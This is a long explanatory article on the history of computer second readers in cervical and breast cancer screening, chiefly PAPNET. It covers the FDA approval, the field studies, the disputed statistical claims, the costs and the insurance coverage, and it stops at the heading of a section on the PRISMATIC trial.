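# Computer second readers for Pap smears and mammograms: their history since the 1990s and what it shows about AI assistance

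## How Pap smears and mammograms are read, and why a second look was wanted

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places in a medical image for a person to check. American companies brought it into cancer screening in the 1990s. PAPNET, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1995, picked out cells on Pap smears, the test for cervical cancer. ImageChecker followed in 1998 and put marks on mammograms, the X-ray test for breast cancer. Both makers sold the computer as a second reader, meaning a person or program that examines a case after the first reader to catch what that reader missed. Screening seemed to need second readers because the first reader looks at many normal images to find a rare abnormal one, and a miss usually stays hidden until the disease becomes apparent.

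### The Pap slide

A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide, and a laboratory stains them. A cytotechnologist, a technician with a year or two of special training, examines the slide under a microscope field by field, puts ink marks beside suspicious cells and passes abnormal slides to a pathologist, the doctor who makes the diagnosis. A slide that the cytotechnologist judges negative normally gets no further review, so no one else is likely to find abnormal cells the cytotechnologist missed.

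The New York pathologist Leopold Koss (1989), in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, put the number of cells on a smear at 50,000 to 300,000. He allowed at least five minutes a slide, which limits anyone to 90 slides in a working day. He thought few people could keep that up and that 50 cases a day was a reasonable limit, though he admitted that no controlled study supported this figure. Koss knew of only one attempt to measure how speed affected accuracy, published only as a meeting abstract. In it, an exceptionally gifted cytotechnologist spent no more than two minutes on each smear. The cytotechnologist set aside 562 of 4,046 adequate cases for further attention, and 17 of them had precancerous lesions. Routine rescreening of the 3,484 cases he passed as normal found five significant abnormalities, including two cancers of the womb lining.

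Eurocytology, an online training resource for cytologists, lists fatigue, interruptions and habituation, in which the brain stops registering a repeated signal, among the usual reasons for missing abnormal cells. The risk of a miss is very high when a smear holds fewer than 50 abnormal cells, which is fewer than one in 6,000 on a slide of 300,000 cells.

American laboratories of the 1990s reported abnormal smears in the categories of the Bethesda System, which experts drew up at meetings in 1988 and 1991. Lieu (1996), in *The Papanicolaou Smear*, explains the main ones for family doctors:

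- **ASCUS** (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance) covers cells that look worse than inflammation would explain but do not meet the criteria for a lesion. Between 10% and 45% of these women prove to have a lesion within a year. The usual advice was to repeat the smear every four to six months for two years.
- **Low-grade lesion** covers mild dysplasia (disordered growth) and the changes that human papillomavirus causes. Doctors either repeated the smear or went on to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and biopsy, the removal of a piece of tissue for the microscope.
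- **High-grade lesion** covers moderate and severe dysplasia and carcinoma in situ, and calls for biopsy and treatment.

A miss is much more serious in some categories than in others. In the literature that Lieu reviewed, mild dysplasia went away on its own in 57% of cases and became invasive cancer in 1%. For severe dysplasia, the figures were 32% and 12%. A second reader that finds many more ASCUS smears may therefore help women less than one that finds a few more high-grade lesions, and a count of abnormal slides found does not reflect this difference.

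### The mammogram

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles. In the 1990s these were sheets of film, which the radiologist hung on a light box and examined with a magnifying glass. The radiologist compared the left breast with the right and the new films with earlier ones. Cancer may appear as a mass, a cluster of tiny calcium specks, or a slight distortion in the tissue pattern. Normal tissue can look like any of these, and dense tissue can hide them.

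The radiologist uses the screening films to decide whether to recall the woman for further X-ray views or an ultrasound scan, not to diagnose cancer. Most recalled women go home reassured after these tests. A minority have a biopsy, which is the only test that can confirm cancer.

### One thousand women

Suppose that 1,000 women are screened and five have breast cancer. The radiologist recalls 100 women, including four of the five with cancer. These round numbers are illustrative but not far from American practice.

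| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 899 of 995, or about 90%. Positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged person has the disease, here 4 of 100, or 4%. Negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared person does not have it, here 899 of 900, or 99.9%.

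A second reader who looks only at the cleared women has one cancer to find among 900 examinations. If that reader recalls just 2% of them, 18 more women come back, and at most one has cancer. The benefit is also hard to measure, because it takes about 100,000 screened women to collect 100 missed cancers.

Researchers therefore often use an enriched reader study, a laboratory test in which readers judge a set of cases where disease is far more common than in real screening. Predictive value does not carry over from such a set to the clinic, because it depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. With 500 cancers among 1,000 cases and the same sensitivity and specificity, about 89% of the flagged cases would have cancer, against 4% in the clinic.

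### The limit on rereading

Pap smears were less accurate than most people supposed. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a 1999 evidence report for the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), pooled the few studies that had checked Pap results against colposcopy or biopsy without serious bias in which women were checked. Specificity was 98%, but sensitivity was 51%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 66%.

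A smear can miss a lesion in two ways. In a sampling error, the abnormal cells never reached the slide, because the instrument missed the lesion or the cells stuck to the instrument. In a detection error, the cells were on the slide, but nobody saw them or recognised them as abnormal. AHRQ attributed about two thirds of these misses to sampling and one third to detection.

Those proportions limit what any rereading can gain. Of 100 women with a lesion, the smear finds 51 and misses 49. Of the 49, about 33 have nothing abnormal on their slides and about 16 have abnormal cells that someone overlooked. A perfect second reader, human or machine, would raise the number found from 51 to about 67. Finding the other 33 requires a better sample, which is why another company of the period sold ThinPrep, a method of rinsing the cells into fluid before putting them on the slide.

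Rereading can help only up to a ceiling, but how high that ceiling is remains less certain. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk*, a trade newsletter article citing the National Institutes of Health, attributes half the misses to sampling and half to oversight, which would raise the ceiling to about 75 women. Lieu's figures suggest a lower one. He reported that good laboratories overlook 5% of smears with a low-grade lesion or worse, and 12.5% if ASCUS counts as well. At those rates, a perfect rereader would add only three to seven women to the 51. Lieu's rates are probably too low, because laboratories measure them by rescreening, and rescreeners miss cells too.

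Some cancers do not show on a mammogram, so no reader can find them. Others are visible, but the radiologist either overlooks them or notices them and judges them harmless. A computer that marks spots on the film can help with cancers the radiologist overlooked, but it helps much less with those the radiologist saw and dismissed.

### The 1987 scandal and the 10% rule

The Pap smear became a scandal in November and December 1987, when Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* published articles on laboratories that missed cervical cancers. He blamed overworked cytotechnologists, poor quality control and badly educated staff, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009). The next year the Pulitzer Prizes honoured his "chilling series of reports" on medical laboratories. Price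 competition was part of the trouble. Some laboratories had charged as little as $1 a smear to attract doctors' other business, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* (1990).

Congress held hearings in the spring of 1988 and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, known as CLIA, that year. The statute (*42 USC 263a*, reproduced by OpenJurist) requires the government to set a maximum number of slides per person per day and criteria for rescreening, a second look at slides already reported as negative. The regulations of February 1992 set the figures: nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must review at least 10% of its negative cases. Under the current text in eCFR, the government's online code, laboratories must pick cases at random, include some from women at higher risk, and finish the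 review before they report the results.

Before the scandal, federal authorities already required the 10% check of laboratories that worked across state lines, and Koss had explained in 1989 why it was weak. At most a tenth of smears show any abnormality, so a small batch of rescreened negatives can easily be all correct without showing much about the laboratory's quality.

*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 positives. Rescreening all 980 negatives turns up five more, so its false-negative rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%, the level above which CDC advised an investigation. Under the 10% rule, the laboratory would rescreen only 98 of the negatives and find, on average, half a missed case. It would catch about one missed case for every 2,000 smears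 it processed, and nine other women would go home with a wrong result. The rule can slowly help show whether a laboratory is competent, but it does very little to protect the individual woman.

Rereading every slide by hand was the obvious remedy, but it was expensive for the few errors it found. In 1993 a Rhode Island hospital closed its laboratory after a federal inspection and reviewed almost 30,000 slides. The CDC noted that the original reading had been right for 99.4% of them. Some laboratories were much worse, including one in California that shut in April 1989 after inspectors found errors in 21% of 1,103 randomly chosen smears, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. British laboratories settled on a cheaper compromise, a rapid look at every negative slide, which Eurocytology describes as more effective than fully rescreening one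 slide in ten. American companies saw room for a machine that would look at all the negative slides and show a person only the doubtful parts.

The measured performance of such a machine would depend heavily on which slides it was given. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists published rates from under 1% to 93%, and much of the spread comes from the choice of slides and the threshold for calling one abnormal. At one community hospital, reviewers found a lesion on 0.48% of 19,623 ordinary negative slides. In another study, reviewers reexamined 17 negative smears from women who were diagnosed with a serious lesion within the next two years, and found a lesion on 65% of the smears. Reviewers look harder when they know there is something to find. Lieu describes lawyers' experts who search old slides for cells that will win a case, and notes that other laboratories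 call most such slides normal when they receive them unannounced among their daily work.

### Two radiologists in Europe

Breast screening programmes in Europe arranged the second look differently. In the second half of the 1980s, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain set up public programmes that invited women in a fixed age range at regular intervals and sent the films to a limited number of specialised centres. With the films in one place and the staff on salary, a centre could have two people read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a joint discussion decides. Britain at first let local units choose whether to use double reading, and the practice spread there during the 1990s.

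Part of the reason for wanting a second look at mammograms was interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. When reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms of women with these cancers, they could see signs of cancer on some of them, though hindsight helped, as it did with the Pap slides. Double reading finds some of these cancers at screening, but it doubles the reading work and can raise the recall rate if either reader alone can call a woman back.

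In the United States a single radiologist usually read each mammogram, often in a small practice, and insurers paid for one reading. A program that could do the second reading for a few dollars had an obvious market there. In Europe, where a second radiologist already read mammograms, the question was whether a program could replace one of the two.

### Neural networks and FDA approval

Attempts to automate the Pap test go back to a machine called the Cytoanalyzer in 1952, according to *Towards Artificial Intelligence Applications in Next Generation Cytopathology* (Giarnieri and Scardapane, 2023). Neural networks reached the field in the 1980s, as a training method called backpropagation became popular.

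A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network adjusts its own internal numbers by working through examples. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes some inputs, say measurements of a cell's size and darkness, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a fixed range:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

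Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is an S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last unit gives a score for how suspicious the object is. Engineers train the network on images that experts have labelled. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the score, and the program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

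The networks of the 1990s were tiny by later standards. Hand-written image processing typically cut out the candidate objects first, and the network scored only those. The deep networks that replaced them after 2012 could learn from the raw image. With either kind, someone must still choose the score above which the program shows an object to a person. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

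To sell such a program for diagnosis, a company needed the FDA's permission. Premarket approval, the agency's strictest route for medical devices, requires the company to give reasonable assurance, though not necessarily from a randomised trial, that the device is safe and effective for the use stated on its label. In August 1995, for instance, an FDA advisory panel recommended PAPNET only for rescreening apparently normal smears, not as the first reader. Approval does not certify that a device saves lives, will do as well in an ordinary clinic as in the company's study, or is worth its price, and it does not oblige insurers to pay.

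By the time of the 1999 AHRQ review, the FDA had approved PAPNET, ThinPrep and AutoPap, a rival device that sorted slides with a conventional algorithm, but their accuracy was still uncertain. The reviewers looked for studies that compared a test with colposcopy or biopsy and reported enough to calculate both sensitivity and specificity. Out of 939 references, they found 84 such studies of the ordinary smear, one of ThinPrep, one of PAPNET and none of AutoPap. They concluded that nobody could yet give an accurate specificity for the new devices, or therefore say how many healthy women each would send for needless follow-up. When they relaxed the standard and accepted another reading of the slide as the truth, the devices showed significant gains in sensitivity, but that comparison leaves out every lesion whose cells never reached the slide.

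## PAPNET as a check on negative Pap smears

Laboratories using PAPNET mailed their slides to its maker, Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, which sent back pictures of the cells most likely to be abnormal. Mark Rutenberg invented the system in 1987 and founded the company the next year, after eight years of managing and marketing defence programmes, according to Neuromedical Systems' *Prospectus Supplement No. 6* (1997). The company said its neural networks came from the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, according to FDA Consumer's *New Devices Aim at Improving Pap Test Accuracy* (1996).

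### From the glass slide to 128 images

NetMed's *Form 10-K* (1997), the annual report of a company that held marketing rights for PAPNET in Ohio and several other states, describes the procedure from the seller's side. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, describe it from a user's side, at a laboratory in Sydney. It went as follows:

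1. A cytotechnologist reads the smear under the microscope in the ordinary way. If the result is negative and the doctor, the patient or the insurer has asked for PAPNET, the laboratory ships the slide to one of the company's scanning centres. Australian slides went to Hong Kong.
2. At the centre, an automated microscope with a video camera scans the slide. A conventional program, the primary classifier, picks out objects that could be abnormal cells.
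3. A neural network scores those objects and keeps the 128 highest-ranked images, each showing a cell or a cluster of cells. The centre records them on digital tape or CD-ROM and returns them with the slide, within two to four working days by the company's account.
4. At the laboratory, a specially trained cytotechnologist looks through the 128 colour images on a monitor. They appear at 200 times magnification, twice the usual power for screening, and the cytotechnologist can enlarge any of them to 400. If they all look normal, the slide stays negative and nobody examines the glass again.
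5. If an image looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist uses its coordinates to find the same cell under the microscope. If the cell still looks abnormal there, the slide goes to a pathologist.

PAPNET's network ranked images from each slide, and the system always showed the top 128, even if the slide was normal. The cytotechnologist therefore could not infer anything about a slide from the number of images. A program with a cut-off score would have shown many cells from a suspicious slide and few or none from a clean one. On a smear of 300,000 cells, 128 images cover roughly one cell in 2,300, or a somewhat larger share if some images show clusters.

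A missed lesion could therefore slip through again in two ways: the network might leave every abnormal cell out of the 128, or the cytotechnologist might look at a picture of one and think it harmless. The quota made the network's failure less likely than it sounds, because one abnormal cell among the 128 was enough. Suppose a slide holds k abnormal cells and each has a chance p of making the selection. If the chances are independent, then

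chance that at least one appears = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If PAPNET's network had only a 30% chance of picking out each abnormal cell, it would have a 99% chance of picking out at least one on a slide with a dozen, and a 51% chance on a slide with two. Cells from one lesion resemble one another, so the network would tend to pick or miss them together, and the true chances would be lower. The calculation still explains why slides with very few abnormal cells, which human screeners find hardest, were hard for PAPNET too.

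With PAPNET, cytotechnologists judged a set of preselected images, nearly all of them normal, instead of searching across a slide. Cytologists in Sydney reviewed an average of 126 slides a day this way, or about 16,000 images.

### The 1995 approval

Neuromedical Systems applied to the FDA in September 1994. The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter on medical devices, reported in *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* that the application included an 18-month trial at ten laboratories, with 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients. The advisory panel voted unanimously for the system in August 1995, and the agency approved it on 8 November with the restriction the panel had recommended. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) describes PAPNET as an adjunct to all standard quality control and mandated rescreening, so a laboratory that bought the service still had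 to rescreen the required 10% of negative smears by hand.

*Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, the Spokesman-Review's report on the panel's meeting, gives the two main results. In a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. The company then checked old smears from 228 women who had since developed serious disease and found that laboratories had missed abnormal cells in 72 cases.

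The 97% figure came from a test in which 43% of the smears were abnormal, many times the share in a working laboratory. People had already recognised these smears as abnormal, so the test showed that PAPNET seldom missed abnormalities people could see, but not whether it could find those they had missed, as a rescreening device must. NetMed's report overstated what the figure showed. It cited a review of six studies in which PAPNET missed 3% of 513 smears known to be abnormal, and compared this with false-negative rates of 10% to 40% for manual screening. The rates are not comparable, because the manual ones include slides that people find hard, which a collection of known abnormal smears tends to leave out.

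Rechecking old smears comes closer to the real task. *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, by Leopold Koss, Sherman and colleagues, reported on such a study in 1997. Koss, the lead author, was the pathologist who had described the weaknesses of the Pap smear in 1989. Ten laboratories searched their files for women with a biopsy-proven high-grade precancerous lesion or invasive cancer, and pulled 487 earlier smears, from 228 women, that they had reported as negative. The newspaper had described all of these women as having cancer. With PAPNET, reviewers found abnormalities on 98 of the smears, which came from 72 of the women (32%).

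For the other 156 women, PAPNET found nothing abnormal on the earlier slides. This split is close to that in the AHRQ review, which attributed about two thirds of misses to sampling. The proportions depend on what counts as a miss. In 28 of the 72 women, the reviewers had found only ASCUS or its glandular equivalent, AGUS (atypical glandular cells of undetermined significance). Excluding those categories, which Koss and colleagues themselves called debatable, leaves 44 women, or 19% of the total.

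Laurie Mango, a scientist at the company, told reporters that PAPNET could have led to a diagnosis at least a year earlier for 92% of the women whose smears had been misread. Her estimate depends on doctors acting on the corrected reports. Some of the 28 women with only ASCUS or AGUS would first have had a repeat smear.

### What "7.1 times more" means

In October 1996 the FDA approved a second claim, allowing Neuromedical Systems to tell laboratories that PAPNET would find "at least 7.1 [times] more false negatives" than people re-examining the same number of presumed negative smears. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* quoted the claim and reported that the supporting study covered more than 16,000 patients and that the company called PAPNET the only Pap testing method entitled to such a claim.

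By specifying "the same number of smears," the FDA compares the two methods slide for slide. This matters because any method that checks every negative slide will find about ten times as many errors as the same method applied to a random tenth.

The number of women who benefit depends on both this ratio and how often ordinary negative slides contain missed lesions. Koss and colleagues measured that rate in their control group of 9,666 consecutive negative smears from the same laboratories. They found low-grade or worse lesions on 127 of them, or 13 per 1,000, and described the result as unexpected. If a human rescreener finds one seventh as many lesions as PAPNET, the human would find about two per 1,000 smears, and PAPNET would find lesions in about 11 more women per 1,000.

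Other laboratories had far fewer missed lesions to find. If PAPNET finds one abnormality in 1,000 smears and the ratio is still 7.1, a human rescreener finds about one in 7,000, so the gain is less than one woman per 1,000. An advertisement could quote the same ratio for either kind of laboratory.

These ratios are also unstable because the human count in the denominator is small. If rescreeners find five missed smears and PAPNET finds 36, the ratio is 7.2. If the rescreeners had found two more, it would be 5.1. Koss and colleagues also reported a figure of 5.1 for the gain over quality-control rescreening. They calculated it from several laboratories' past records, with no second team of people checking the same slides. In *Neural Network-Assisted Analysis and Microscopic Rescreening in Presumed Negative Cervical Cytologic Smears*, Mango and Valente (1998) did compare PAPNET-assisted review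 with unassisted rescreening, using control smears from three university laboratories. Mango was a company scientist and had a stake in the result.

The company also advertised that PAPNET raised the detection of abnormal smears by up to 30%. This percentage has yet another base, the number of abnormal smears that the first reading had already found, so it can describe the same set of slides as the much larger factor of seven.

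### Sydney, 1995

Farnsworth and colleagues used PAPNET in the daily work of a large laboratory and reported no financial connection with its maker. The laboratory received 60,317 smears between 23 January and 30 September 1995. Staff first read every smear by hand. They then sent for PAPNET review all 54,658 smears they had called negative, all those they had called technically unsatisfactory, and a random 1,022 of the 3,840 they had called abnormal. Those reviewing the PAPNET images did not know the first result.

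Of the 54,658 negative smears, 266 turned out to be abnormal on the second look: 32 ASCUS, 217 low-grade lesions and 17 high-grade lesions. This was 7% more abnormal smears than the first reading had found, well short of the advertised 30%, and one new finding for every 205 negative slides. For high-grade smears, which matter most, the increase was 4%, or one new finding for every 3,215 negative slides.

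Farnsworth and colleagues then followed up the 80 women whom doctors sent for colposcopy because of the new findings. Biopsies confirmed a high-grade lesion in 15 of the 17 women with a high-grade smear, and found seven more among women whose smears PAPNET readers had graded as ASCUS or low-grade. The true total may be higher than 22, because 28 of the 80 women had no biopsy result by the time of writing. Most of the 217 women with a new low-grade smear had no recommendation for colposcopy, and nobody checked those findings against tissue.

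These 22 women are the best evidence in PAPNET's favour. A competent laboratory had told them that their smears were normal, but the machine-assisted reading found abnormalities, and biopsy confirmed precancer that called for treatment. At the American price of $18 a slide, checking 54,658 smears would have cost nearly $1 million, or about $45,000 per woman.

However, nobody in the study rescreened the same 54,658 slides by hand. Farnsworth and colleagues concluded that PAPNET detects more abnormal smears than manual screening, but they had compared one manual reading with a manual reading followed by PAPNET. A second manual reading would also have found some abnormal smears. At the American community hospital in the CDC's list, human reviewers found lesions on 0.48% of negative slides, slightly more than the 0.43% that PAPNET found in Sydney. The hospitals and their patients differed, so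 this does not show that people would have matched PAPNET in Sydney, but the Sydney data do not rule it out.

The random sample of abnormal smears tested whether PAPNET reviewers would miss abnormalities. They recognised all 122 high-grade smears and both cancers, but called 98 of the 807 low-grade smears and 14 of the 91 ASCUS smears normal. Overall they picked up 89% of what the first readers had called abnormal, compared with 97% in the company's test for the FDA. Some of the 112 disagreements may have been false alarms by the first reader, since cytologists disagree most often about ASCUS and low-grade smears.

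Farnsworth and colleagues also reported that cytologists averaged 126 slides a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 in ordinary screening. Their speed depended on how often they rechecked cases under the microscope. One might recheck 10% of cases and another 90%, even though both were looking at the same network's output. Someone who rechecks 90% is using PAPNET as little more than a guide to where to point the microscope, while someone who rechecks 10% relies on it for most of the search.

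In the authors' experience, the first readers became more cautious rather than more relaxed when they knew that a computer would check their negatives. The authors did not measure this, for example by comparing the first readers' detection rates before and after January 1995.

### The armed forces study, 1998

The study most damaging to PAPNET, *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues, 1998), came from the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington. It used 5,478 smears from women aged 12 to 88 who had attended Air Force clinics in the United States and Japan in 1994 and 1995. All the smears had passed the first reading and the laboratory's random rescreening as normal or showing only benign changes.

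PAPNET review sent 1,614 of the smears, or 29%, back to the microscope. In *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, a summary for the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre, Chang and Blank report that 1,166 of these were sent back because the images showed no definite cells from the endocervix, the canal of the cervix, rather than because of suspicious cells. A lack of endocervical cells suggests that the doctor may not have sampled the zone where most cervical cancers start. Under the microscope, 22% of these 1,166 slides turned out to contain the cells. The quota of 128 images per slide probably contributed, since a network that ranks cells by how abnormal they look would rank healthy endocervical cells low.

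The other 448 slides went back to the microscope for reasons that included atypical cells, uninterpretable images and too little material. Eleven of them reached a panel of three cytotechnologists and three pathologists, which reclassified five as ASCUS and one as AGUS. The panel found no low-grade or high-grade lesions, although follow-up showed a low-grade lesion in the woman with AGUS. PAPNET therefore led to one changed report for every 913 smears, and each changed report required a person to re-examine 269 slides under the microscope.

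O'Leary and colleagues calculated a cost of $5,825 to $33,781 for each additional ASCUS or AGUS diagnosis. The upper figure works out to $37 per smear, about what patients paid, and the lower one to a little over $6. They also expected each additional low-grade lesion to cost $17,475 to $101,343. That is exactly three times as much, which implies that two of the six women had such a lesion, but follow-up had found only one.

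A later JAMA news release, *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), presents the projected two cases as a result, reporting one additional diagnosis of human papillomavirus for every 2,739 smears. It also compares the $33,781 with $1,065 for each abnormal smear identified by manual rescreening, and arrives at a cost 20 to 30 times higher. But the $33,781 is the cost of each extra finding on slides that had already passed the laboratory's own checks. Extra findings generally cost more than the first ones, so the comparison exaggerates PAPNET's disadvantage.

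Even so, George Lundberg, the journal's editor, said that "a prudent health care system would not apply this device for widespread use".

PAPNET's defenders had a reasonable answer, which was that the armed forces laboratory was unusually good and had left little to find. *Costs and outcomes of PAPNET secondary screening technology for cervical cytologic evaluation* (Brotzman, Kretzchmar and colleagues, 1999) describes a smaller study that fits this explanation. PAPNET rescreening of 1,200 negative smears from a community hospital found eight cases of ASCUS and no lesions. The rate of changed reports was similar to that from the hospital's ordinary 10% rescreening, far from seven times higher, though with only eight cases the comparison is rough. Brotzman and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with few abnormal smears, good staff and proper quality control might gain little.

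| Study | Negative smears checked | New ASCUS or AGUS | New low-grade or worse | Lesions per 1,000 smears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koss and colleagues, control smears | 9,666 | – | 127 | 13.1 |
| Farnsworth and colleagues | 54,658 | 32 | 234 | 4.3 |
| O'Leary and colleagues | 5,478 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Brotzman and colleagues | 1,200 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Chance cannot explain the differences between these results. At the Sydney rate, the armed forces smears should have yielded about 23 new lesions, and at the rate Koss and colleagues found, more than 70. Laboratory quality probably explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the ten laboratories in the Koss study also followed the federal quality rules. The armed forces laboratory also required a six-person panel to agree to any change in diagnosis, whereas in Sydney the laboratory's cytopathologist decided. A borderline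 smear is much more likely to be counted as a missed lesion under the Sydney arrangement.

The armed forces study was also too small to settle the most important question, how well PAPNET finds high-grade lesions. Sydney's rate of new high-grade smears was 0.31 per 1,000. At that rate, the expected number among the 5,478 armed forces slides would have been 1.7, with nearly one chance in five of finding none. The study gives good evidence that PAPNET found few minor abnormalities in that laboratory, but almost no evidence about high-grade lesions. A trial able to detect Sydney's rate reliably would have needed two or three times as many slides.

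### Price, advertising and insurers

According to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1*, Neuromedical Systems put PAPNET on sale on 1 December 1995, charging laboratories $18 a slide and estimating that patients would pay $35. The company was about to sell shares to the public and expected to raise $75.1 million for marketing and expansion. By the end of 1996, 201 American laboratories offered the test.

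Brotzman and colleagues found PAPNET expensive and slow at a community hospital that handled 6,000 smears a year. Checking all the negative smears with PAPNET would have cost the hospital $102,600, while having a second cytotechnologist read them would have cost $11,977. PAPNET results took an average of 13.9 days, compared with 3.9 days for manual review and the two to four working days the company quoted for returning slides. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* adds that slides may be damaged in transit, and each is the only copy. The rival AutoPap machine stayed in the laboratory and added only $8 to $12 to the cost of a smear.

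Laboratories had little reason to absorb the cost, so the company ran a large advertising campaign urging women, who would have to pay for the test themselves, to ask their doctors for it. In the first month, 7,000 women telephoned for information. *Payment goes political* (1997), an article for doctors' practices, describes the result. When a woman asked for a computer check on her smear and her insurer declined to pay $40 for it, the doctor had to explain why. One practice manager in Michigan expected patients to blame the practice if it did not offer PAPNET. A gynaecology practice in Colorado, whose patients were asking about the magazine advertisements, consulted its laboratory, which thought the test redundant.

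Fear of lawsuits pushed in the same direction. NetMed listed a lower risk of malpractice claims among PAPNET's benefits. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998), written for hospital risk managers, reports a dilemma raised by ECRI, a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical devices. A pathologist who told doctors about the new test might reduce the laboratory's legal risk, but the doctors might then worry about being sued if they didn't tell their patients. A device could therefore spread because of legal risk, whether or not it improved detection.

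Most insurers did not pay for PAPNET, and neither did Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older and poorer Americans. The company's first agreement was with an insurer called MagnaCare. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that MagnaCare covered about 3 million people, and that Neuromedical Systems expected a quarter of them to have the test and sales to reach $30,000 a month. These estimates are inconsistent. At $30 to $40 a test, $30,000 pays for at most 1,000 tests a month, and testing 750,000 people would have brought in more than $20 million.

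A bigger agreement followed in February 1997, when Blue Cross Blue Shield of Ohio agreed to cover PAPNET for all of its roughly 1.5 million members and to recommend it for every negative smear. NetMed hoped to win over other insurers with a cost-effectiveness study in the journal *Acta Cytologica*. This was probably *Cost-Effectiveness of Rescreening Conventionally Prepared Cervical Smears by PAPNET Testing* (Schechter, 1996), which adapted a model originally built for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Such a model has to assume how many serious lesions the rescreening will find, and the field studies disagreed about that number. *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* (May 1998) reported that most insurers still did not pay and that patients bore the cost.

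Americans had about 50 million Pap smears a year. If nine in ten were negative, checking all the negatives at $18 each would have cost laboratories about $800 million annually. If the Sydney results had held across the country, the checks would have found some 18,000 high-grade lesions a year, many of which the women's next smears would have caught anyway.

### Women with no smear to check

Rescreening can help only women who have had a smear. FDA Consumer reported nearly 5,000 deaths a year from cervical cancer and told readers that getting screened was the most important step, ahead of any new device. O'Leary and colleagues argued that reaching women who had never had a Pap smear was likely to prevent far more illness and death per dollar than rechecking the negative smears of women already being screened.

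Figures from Switzerland support this. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of newer screening methods, states that most Swiss women with cervical cancer had never had a Pap test or had not had one in the previous five years. But it also cites research in which 40% of cervical cancers occurred in women with a recent negative result. Both groups were substantial, but the case against PAPNET does not depend on the second being negligible. The money spent rechecking a regular attender's slide could instead pay to screen a woman who was not being tested, and the regular attender already had another safeguard.

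That safeguard was her next smear. High-grade lesions usually take 10 to 15 years to become cancer, so a lesion that one smear misses is generally still treatable at the next. By the AHRQ figures, a perfect rereading would raise the number of lesions found from 51 in 100 to about 67. If the 49 women whose lesions were missed have another smear a year later, with the same 51% chance of detection, it finds 25 more, for a total of 76. The total would be somewhat lower in practice, because the doctor's instrument may miss a small or awkwardly placed lesion both times.

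## PAPNET as the first reader, and the end of its maker

PAPNET's price was hard to justify while it only checked slides that a person had already read. If its 128 images replaced that first reading, it would also save some of the time a cytotechnologist spends searching the slide.

### Replacing the first look

Primary screening is the first examination of a slide and the basis for the laboratory's report. When PAPNET is used for primary screening, the centre scans the smear before anyone has read it. The remaining steps are the same as in rescreening.

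A rescreening program can only add to what the first reader found, so a lesion it misses leaves the woman no worse off than if it had not been used. As first reader, PAPNET could miss a lesion that a person at the microscope would have caught. To give a buyer a fair comparison, a test therefore has to use both PAPNET and manual screening on the same slides, and count the lesions PAPNET misses as well as the extra ones it finds. If the two methods are equally accurate, PAPNET can still be the better choice, provided it is quicker.

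As in Sydney, the time saved depends on how often readers go back to the slide under the microscope. Kok, van der Schouw and colleagues (2001), in *Neural network‐based screening (NNS) in cervical cytology*, tested diagnosis without the microscope. They took 985 cases that cytologists had already diagnosed using the images and the microscope together, 192 of them from women with precancer or cancer, and had them diagnosed again from the images alone. They scored each method by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one (guessing would score 50%). For high-grade lesions, the images alone scored 81% and the images with the microscope 78%, which is no real difference. For low-grade lesions, the images alone did worse, at 75% against 81%.

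Britain had a particular reason to want to save screeners' time, because its laboratories read 4.1 million smears a year in England and Wales and could not recruit or keep enough screeners, according to *Cervical screening programmes* (Willis, Barton and colleagues, 2005), an assessment for the National Health Service (NHS). Willis, Barton and colleagues also describe how bad publicity about missed cancers made screeners more inclined to call slides abnormal, which created more work.

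### The PRISMATIC trial

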